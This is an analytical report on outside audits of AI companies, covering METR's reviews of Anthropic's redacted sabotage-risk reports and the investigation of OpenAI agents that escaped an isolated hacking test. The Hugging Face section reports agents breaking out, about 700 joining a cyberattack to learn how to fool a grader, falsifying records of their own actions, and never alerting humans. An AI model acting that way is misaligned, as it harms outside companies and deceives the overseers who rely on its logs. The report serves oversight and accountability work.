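The first investigation concerned AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company in which Microsoft's venture fund had invested. In 2019 journalists reported that the technology supported a secret programme to watch Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft hired a Covington team led by Eric Holder, the former US attorney general, to investigate. In March 2020 the two companies announced that AnyVision's technology did not power, and had not previously powered, a mass surveillance programme in the West Bank, although border crossing checkpoints did use it.

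Microsoft nevertheless sold its stake and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell face recognition. It explained that a small shareholder doesn't get enough oversight or control of such sensitive technology. Unusually, the company went further than the published findings required. The public got only a short account of those findings, so outsiders could not judge how the investigators had distinguished a checkpoint system from mass surveillance.

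In the second case, Microsoft announced in May 2025 that an internal review, with help from an outside firm it did not name, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

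Microsoft then commissioned Covington, with technical consultants, to investigate this allegation. In September it announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that it had cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial documents and internal messages. They did not open the customer's stored data, because of Microsoft's privacy commitments.

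The two 2025 reviews asked somewhat different questions, so the second did not strictly refute the first. But it shows that a finding of "no evidence" can mean little when reviewers can't see the relevant activity, and that a specific tip can help a lot. In this case the tip came from outside reporters, who had no access to Microsoft's systems beyond what their sources gave them. Law firms are also limited as public auditors because their lawyers owe their duties to the client, which normally decides how much of their advice to release.

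### Could a membership body audit its members?

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded Partnership on AI. They planned a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members to stop companies from dominating it. Its members include both companies and charities, which might make it a suitable organisation to host audits.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the partnership in October 2020. It had found no sign that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. The two also disagreed over face recognition because Access Now wanted to ban uses that enable mass surveillance. This is one dissatisfied member's judgement, and private persuasion is hard to observe, as the Axon board's confidential meetings show. But the partnership's arrangements did not oblige companies to open their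 records or accept findings. Its work on AI assurance, the checks that give outsiders grounds to trust an AI system, still consists of guidance and discussion, and it does not inspect members.

If the partnership had its own inspectors, new difficulties would arise. A large member could threaten to withdraw its money, or could leave. Its rivals on the board might try to learn its trade secrets from an inspection, or press for a harsher report than it deserved. The companies might also agree to go easy on one another. Having as many charities as companies on the board would help balance the votes, but it wouldn't replace the income if a company left.

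The members do have one good reason to want strict inspections, because a disaster at one company could lead to tighter rules and public anger for all of them. American nuclear plant operators acted on that reasoning after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects and rates its own members' plants.

The nuclear institute had advantages that an AI body would lack. A government regulator also inspects the plants and can shut them down. Insurers take the institute's ratings into account, so a bad rating costs money. Power companies have also had less reason to hide their methods from one another than AI developers, who compete for the same customers and staff. The institute keeps its plant reports confidential, so even a successful copy for AI might improve safety inside the companies without giving the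 public any reports.

A membership body could reduce these problems by collecting several years' fees in advance, letting people from outside the industry appoint the inspectors, and requiring members to accept publication as a condition of joining. It would work much like an independent auditor funded by an industry levy, but membership would be voluntary, so companies that disliked the terms could stay out, as they can with Partnership on AI now.

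## Cases of outside review of redacted company risk reports

Since October 2025, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic writes each report and marks the passages it wants to keep secret. METR reads the full version, asks questions, and publishes a review of both the argument and the redactions. The public sees only the redacted version of the report.

Material can be removed from both Anthropic's report and METR's review of it. Readers can rely only on METR to tell them whether Anthropic's redactions were fair, so it matters whether Anthropic can also edit the review.

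Anthropic decides which risks to discuss and what evidence to present. METR looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's argument but does not develop a separate one.

### The pilot review of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined sabotage risk, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic asked an internal "stress-testing" team and METR for separate reviews, as practice for duties it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

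METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an exchange with Anthropic that lasted about two months. METR saw the full report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its capability thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

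METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment depended on. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. Among other things, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and to say whether it knew of any reason the test results would be especially misleading. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

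Anthropic had to correct at least one of its answers to METR. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it responds, and Anthropic monitors that reasoning for signs of trouble. If training rewards the model for reasoning that looks good, the reasoning becomes weaker evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR prompted this correction without special access to the model.

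Anthropic's redactions were fairly small. They covered technical details of how it trains models and filters their training data, how its models differ across generations, and the state of some internal research. METR assessed them on four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public, which were the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity.
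- Balance: whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be confident that the rest of the text was intact. According to Anthropic (2025), its technical employees could also read the redacted passages. This gave METR some extra protection against false statements, because an engineer might notice one that an outsider would miss.

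One set of redactions did matter to METR's assessment. Anthropic's argument rested partly on the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically different from Opus 4. It supported this partly with an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with unchanged methods. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the estimate secret but recommended that it summarise what was missing. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared such an estimate with METR. METR could not directly verify the figure and had to trust Anthropic, while the public had to trust METR's judgement of evidence it could not see.

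METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests and monitoring would reveal a model with bad intentions.

### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It drew on the full report, a draft of the internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

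Anthropic had redacted five passages and explained each in a footnote. It labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR broadly accepted the labels but pointed out that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security". METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside.

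The private messages between METR and Anthropic were a larger gap. METR softened or dropped some of its objections because of information in these messages, but did not review whether Anthropic should have published that information. For example, METR initially found the evidence inadequate on whether Anthropic's training tasks gave models an incentive to seek power. Anthropic then privately shared more results from an automated scan of those tasks, and METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, though a basic check by Anthropic staff suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest. Readers know why METR changed its assessment, but they cannot examine the additional results.

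In another message, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably less capable at this than Anthropic had reported, which slightly reassured METR. But the mistake also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

METR reviewed both the draft it received on 11 February and a revised version from 3 March. It dropped two significant and six minor issues because of the revisions. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the first, because it covers the report as originally received. This is good practice. Correcting every flaw a reviewer finds improves the report, but readers also need to know how well the company reasons without that help, since it makes many decisions without outside review.

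METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. METR was more confident in its overall verdict because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

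### A survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical in its May 2026 review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

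METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows why it is useful for outside reviewers to see a survey's original questions. Anthropic gave METR the questionnaire, details of its follow-up with respondents, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR found several problems with the survey.

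The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 49%. Sixteen answers of "Unlikely" therefore could not show that the chance was very low.

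Anthropic also told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the capability in or out. METR thought the wording might encourage answers that ruled it out. Five of the 16 employees gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they meant, so the follow-up could lower the overall result but was unlikely to raise it. METR saw only summaries of the conversations but found no reason to believe they put strong pressure on anyone.

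Afterwards, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in its original review because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the issue from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR found that the risk report on Opus 4.6 did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed in the end because of its own tests, and because after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was substantially automating any relevant field.

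Public use provides helpful evidence, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and there is none for a model that a company uses only internally. If a future model were dangerous, waiting a few months to see whether anything went wrong could allow harm before anyone recognised the danger.

METR's rating system somewhat obscured how serious the finding was. METR reserved the label "critical" for problems that made it significantly disagree with a report's key conclusion. Because outside evidence supported the conclusion, METR labelled no flaw in the argument critical and put "Agree" beside the main claim in its table. METR said that without the outside evidence it would probably have requested much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been reassuring. Rating the strength of a company's argument separately from the likely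 truth of its conclusion would avoid this confusion.

The section contained no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey and Anthropic's internal tests. METR did not consider whether Anthropic should have published this evidence. The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because a company can avoid redactions by never including sensitive evidence in the report.

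### A lighter review in October 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long, in August 2026 and raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also included a review of the misalignment argument, written by Claude. Because Claude is the company's own model, its review may be useful as an extra check but does not add independence.

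Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced that METR would get employee-like access, so the new access terms did not apply. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

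So METR had less evidence than in the pilot a year earlier, although Anthropic now rated the risk as higher. A sensible rule would require more access whenever a company raises its own estimate of the risk.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing from the company, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions. Anthropic's conduct here is reassuring, but it also had little reason to redact the review, since METR had not collected any additional secrets. METR had much deeper access for its November assessment, and disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from it.

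Redaction can also make a report sound more certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the public version of the August report said Anthropic's research had accelerated by less than a factor of two, while the private version said it was plausible that the acceleration had exceeded a factor of two.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In late 2025, METR (2025) announced plans to assess the whole frontier industry regularly and reach its own view of the danger. It published the first assessment in May 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against shutdown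 attempts.

The process had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also provided non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
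4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

The companies had no right to approve the final document. METR sent them the draft as a notice, though it made small edits in response to comments. METR therefore had more editorial freedom than in its reviews of Anthropic's reports, where Anthropic could block publication.

However, any company could leave without the public knowing until it approved the release of its information. If five companies had started and the one with the worst results had left, the public report would have looked much the same as if only four had taken part. METR could have prevented this by naming the participants at the start.

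METR said it offered this option because its work depends on strong relationships with the companies. That dependence influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

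Leaving out weak and marginal claims is normal editing, but METR described doing so only for claims that would embarrass a company. If an evaluator holds unflattering statements to a higher standard than flattering ones, its report will be too favourable to the company even if every sentence is true. Avoiding comparisons between companies also makes a report less useful to customers and regulators, who may mainly want to know which company has the weakest safeguards.

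*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is much harsher, arguing that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges believes accountants' independence rules would probably force METR to step aside.

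The comparison with accountants is fair, and METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report supports part of the criticism. But METR published serious objections to Anthropic's reasoning in March and May 2026, even though Anthropic could have vetoed both reviews. METR agreed with the overall conclusion in all four reviews, but that doesn't show whether it was strict or lenient, because either kind of reviewer would have agreed if the risks really were low. A harder test would be a case in which METR believed the risk was high and the company still wanted to release the model.

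### How redaction statements developed

METR introduced its redaction statements gradually. In the pilot it described Anthropic's checks in an appendix. By May 2026 it was putting a short statement at the top of the Frontier Risk Report, and the later reviews of Anthropic carried one too. The companies' powers over METR's own text also changed:

| METR publication | What the company could do | What METR disclosed about changes |
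|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Check the text before publication, on an informal understanding that this was to prevent leaks | Anthropic made no modifications |
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Redact or veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withhold its own non-public information, or leave silently | No unmarked redactions that were important to the conclusions |
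| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redact or veto | No redactions and no changed conclusions |

The statement in the Frontier Risk Report allows much undisclosed editing. It covers only removals that METR considered important to its conclusions, which METR acknowledged was a subjective judgement. The companies removed several interesting supporting details without triggering a warning. The October statement is more useful because it discloses both what Anthropic was entitled to do and what it did.

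By November, the standard wording also set out METR's right to disclose redactions, as in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

METR set a useful precedent by counting the March rewording as a redaction, even though METR changed the sentence itself. If such changes didn't count, a company could get a vaguer report by asking the evaluator to rephrase passages, and the evaluator could still truthfully say that nothing had been removed.

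Announcing a review in advance can reveal a company's veto over its publication, which a redaction statement can't do. For the March and May reviews, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was in progress. METR wants future agreements to let companies make redactions but give them no general veto over publication.

### How far the reviews depended on good faith

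When METR announced the pilot review, it acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith. It added that its current practices would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

METR could not verify the estimates of effective compute in the pilot. It relied on Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a breach of company policy related to sabotage risks. In the May review, it had to judge the conversations with survey respondents from the company's summaries.

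METR tried to check the pilot's checklist independently. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system. METR could also contact other employees privately. But it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

One employee interview is a very weak test of whether a company's answers are true. Suppose one in five relevant employees knew an answer was false and would have told METR. Interviewing one randomly chosen employee would have a 20% chance of exposing the false answer, while interviewing ten would have about an 89% chance. Employees who volunteer for interviews may also be more comfortable with the company's position than those who stay silent.

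There are reasons to take the reviews seriously. Many people would have to keep quiet for Anthropic to lie outright about how it trained a model, and METR asked the company to let employees see the checklist answers so that someone could object. The correction about training pressure shows that an honest company can give a wrong answer because its staff have misunderstood each other. Questions from outside can catch that kind of error with little effort.

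Selective disclosure is harder to catch than a lie, because a company can answer every question truthfully and still fail to mention an awkward experiment that the reviewer doesn't know about. METR tried to prevent this with a checklist that required Anthropic to confirm it had shared everything researchers would consider essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities. But deciding what is essential takes judgement, and an optimistic manager might leave something out in good faith. Cotra notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure a model's tendency to resist human control, which makes such omissions easier to defend.

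It was also relatively easy for Anthropic to act in good faith in these cases, since METR agreed each time that the risk was low and no review called for Anthropic to withdraw a model. A company facing a delayed launch would have a stronger reason to give misleading answers. Reviewers could prepare for that by choosing interviewees at random from a staff list, reading original survey responses instead of summaries, and checking a sample of the company's figures against its internal records.

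## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had much more to lose from outside scrutiny in summer 2026, after its AI agents attacked another company. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from the internet. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff noticed suspicious activity in OpenAI's systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

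According to The Decoder, METR was already calling on companies to log incidents of agents misbehaving and to let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the company's own findings. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt worked as a contractor for METR.

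### The terms

The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

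The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question and also set the period, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later.

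The agreement left out a good deal:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the intrusion went
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies
- the agents' unauthorised communication since May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July

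METR's outline of what such an investigation could cover had included the first three. METR had called for inquiries into causes but had to accept one that excluded causes.

The investigators also had no access to the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators couldn't rerun the test with one condition changed, which is how researchers normally check a suspected cause.

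### Why the return visits mattered

The investigators began their first visit with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They later received about 200 more, and the full record of the agents' messages arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On their second visit, the investigators tested how much relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could find the senders of only three of those 15 in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

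For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search much like one the investigators had proposed. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, and probably identified the agent behind another six. They learned only then that agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions, which a report written after the planned two days would have missed.

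The investigators had no power to demand records. In early August they offered OpenAI a choice between supplying fuller data and accepting a report that made its limits clear. OpenAI chose the limited report because collecting the data would take too long. It changed its mind after the investigators measured how much was missing and showed in their next draft that the data left out most of the activity. Other auditors could use the same approach, provided the company can't delete the passage about missing data.

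### Using OpenAI's model to investigate OpenAI's models

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, reading all 1,300 would take one person more than 30 working years.

Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. Perrigo reported in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026) that they warned relying on AI could weaken the investigation. The assistants overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's malicious submission to Hugging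 Face without making clear that the agent had deceptively labelled it as harmless.

The investigators caught these errors but expected they had missed others. They could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of it. Rules on auditor independence cover money and careers, and will probably need to cover the auditor's tools too. A model from another developer could have reread a sample of the transcripts. If that model had downloadable weights, OpenAI could have run it on its own machines without sending secrets to a competitor.

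### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators had the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. This arrangement was less restrictive than the one in October 2025, when METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on another model under a nondisclosure agreement that required the company's approval of the text.

When OpenAI removed something, it and the investigators tried to agree on how to describe what was missing. According to a redaction statement on the report's first page, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". As in METR's Frontier Risk Report, smaller removals may be unmarked.

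The tightest limit on the public report was on quoting the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators chose which. They paraphrased others in curly brackets, and added angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent had meant. They omitted at least one passage because they didn't understand it well enough to paraphrase.

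Exact wording matters in judging whether an agent meant to deceive someone. In one paraphrased passage, an agent considered a method because it would look less suspicious. The investigators' AI assistant interpreted this as less suspicious to an automated filter, not to a person. Because the passage is paraphrased, readers can't check that interpretation against the original words.

OpenAI also removed some numbers and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. In its own report, OpenAI disclosed that it trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, but outsiders can't tell how much of the missing context this covers. The investigators first estimated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity, then lowered the estimate to 3–4% for reasons that OpenAI redacted. This figure matters little, because tracing the messages gave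 a similar result.

The redaction statement doesn't cover the changes the investigators made to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the drafts. A change of emphasis can affect readers more than a missing number. Releasing an earlier draft with the secrets removed, much as METR did with its review of the Opus 4.6 report, would have let readers see these changes.

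### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI and the investigators both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | About 1,200 exchanged messages; about 700 joined the attack | No count |
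| Agents' reasoning | Thirty direct quotations and many paraphrases | No quotations |
| Main motive for the attack | To learn how the scoring worked and trick it | To find solutions to the test |
| Tampering with records | At least 96 transcripts altered, in small and obvious trials | No effect on the logs that graders or monitors see |
| Early warnings | Brief mention of an outage and security investigation in early July | Several, from late May to early July |
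| Causes in training | Out of scope | Training sometimes rewarded cheating |
| Remedies | Out of scope | Plans for security, monitoring, training and incident response |

The investigators' main contribution was evidence about how the agents reasoned. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. OpenAI's report contains no comparable finding.

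The two reports also disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the investigators, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks as intended. But they expected the scoring system to check how they had got the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, which was a motive for some agents. The difference affects the remedy, because locking away the answers would do little to stop agents trying to deceive a grader.

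The disagreement about tampering is potentially more serious, because OpenAI's plans rely heavily on monitoring what agents write and do. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different records from the transcripts the investigators read, but this is not clear from either report. OpenAI had the investigators' draft for a week before publication, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their scope. A short joint note on where they disagreed would have been useful.

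OpenAI's report included more information about the company itself, some of it unflattering. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents taking the same test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI paused some tests after an outage in early July and resumed them on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again. The company conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

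The investigators from METR and Redwood could not ask the staff who made those decisions why they made them. OpenAI had other outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate key findings, but it had retained them to assist its lawyers. Zvi Mowshowitz found the investigators' report far more revealing than OpenAI's, which he thought showed little reflection on decision-making or safety culture (Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026)). But the agreed questions, which were about how the models behaved, did not cover those subjects either, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how its managers acted.

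### Whether it was independent

Critics argued that no other industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, supplied the data, could remove text from the report and will decide whether to invite the same people next time. It also got credit for openness while keeping outsiders from investigating the break-in to its own systems. One critic thought METR should have publicly withdrawn when it couldn't examine how the agents began coordinating. Another wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

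In a footnote to their report, the investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledged that this had influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but said they stood by their "substantive claims and conclusions". They also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and for bringing them in while its own investigation was still under way.

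That footnote largely settles the question of independence. The investigators acknowledged that pressure over future access influenced the report. The bias was probably towards gentler wording and fewer challenges to redactions, but readers can't tell how large it was. It clearly wasn't strong enough to suppress the main findings. An investigator controlled by OpenAI probably wouldn't have reported that 700 of the company's agents joined a cyberattack, or contradicted the company's account of why they did.

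If METR had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's report. METR was probably right to stay, although accepting such narrow terms makes it easier for the next company to offer the same. The limits on scope hurt the public more than the redactions did, because the investigators could at least study the redacted material before drawing their conclusions.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the scope of the investigation only eight days after the company's public admission, when nobody yet knew how far back the problem went. Companies and evaluators could agree on the scope before an incident happens, and allow investigators to extend the period they examine if they find evidence of relevant events outside it. Several companies have since pledged deeper access for outside evaluators. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but a company can file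 a report without giving anyone the access needed to check it.

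## Cases of evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In a 12 September essay urging the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier company to give a team of evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", and said Anthropic would go ahead on its own. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Gyges quotes the passage, which compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

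OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei also said evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI promised them "editorial independence", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026).

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to less. According to Anthropic, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under that wording, a company could keep its promise with a few days of black-box testing. The government showed little interest in demanding more. A White House official told Curi that companies so worried about their models "have every right, reason and ability to throttle" them.

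The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with its open letter on the conditions for embedding evaluators. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists in the field. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own risk assessors
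- direct access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view

METR belongs to the forum, so some of the people setting the conditions were also in a position to do the work. This gave the forum a reason to ask for a lot at the start, though it doesn't make the conditions unreasonable.

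### Why Apollo wanted evaluators inside

Apollo Research argued for embedded evaluators on 29 September, with the Hugging Face incident as its main example. Testing the finished model could not have caught the agents in that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A badly behaved model in internal use might also interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo therefore wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

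It also insists on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is a smaller demand than full freedom to publish, and a company can grant it without giving away trade secrets.

Apollo is right about the timing, but people with access can still miss a problem or fail to act on it. OpenAI's own staff had full access in June, and when an alert led them to the agents taking the hacking test, they advised that the test could continue. An embedded evaluator would have helped only by looking in the right place and being more willing to object than the staff were.

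### Bargaining over what evaluators may publish

In October, soon after the promises of editorial freedom, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one company might take its secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

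The fear is reasonable because there are few evaluators, they move among a small number of companies, and a single remark about how a rival trained its model could be very valuable. But both precautions would have drawbacks. Employees are likely to speak less freely about a manager when a colleague is in the room. A ban on working at two companies would do little harm if it covered only individual evaluators, since METR could use separate teams. If it covered whole organisations, each company would get fewer experienced evaluators, and nobody could compare safeguards across the industry at first hand.

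A third person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, said the information a company considers its most valuable intellectual property often overlaps with the information needed to judge a model's risk. No precaution against leaks would solve this problem.

On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

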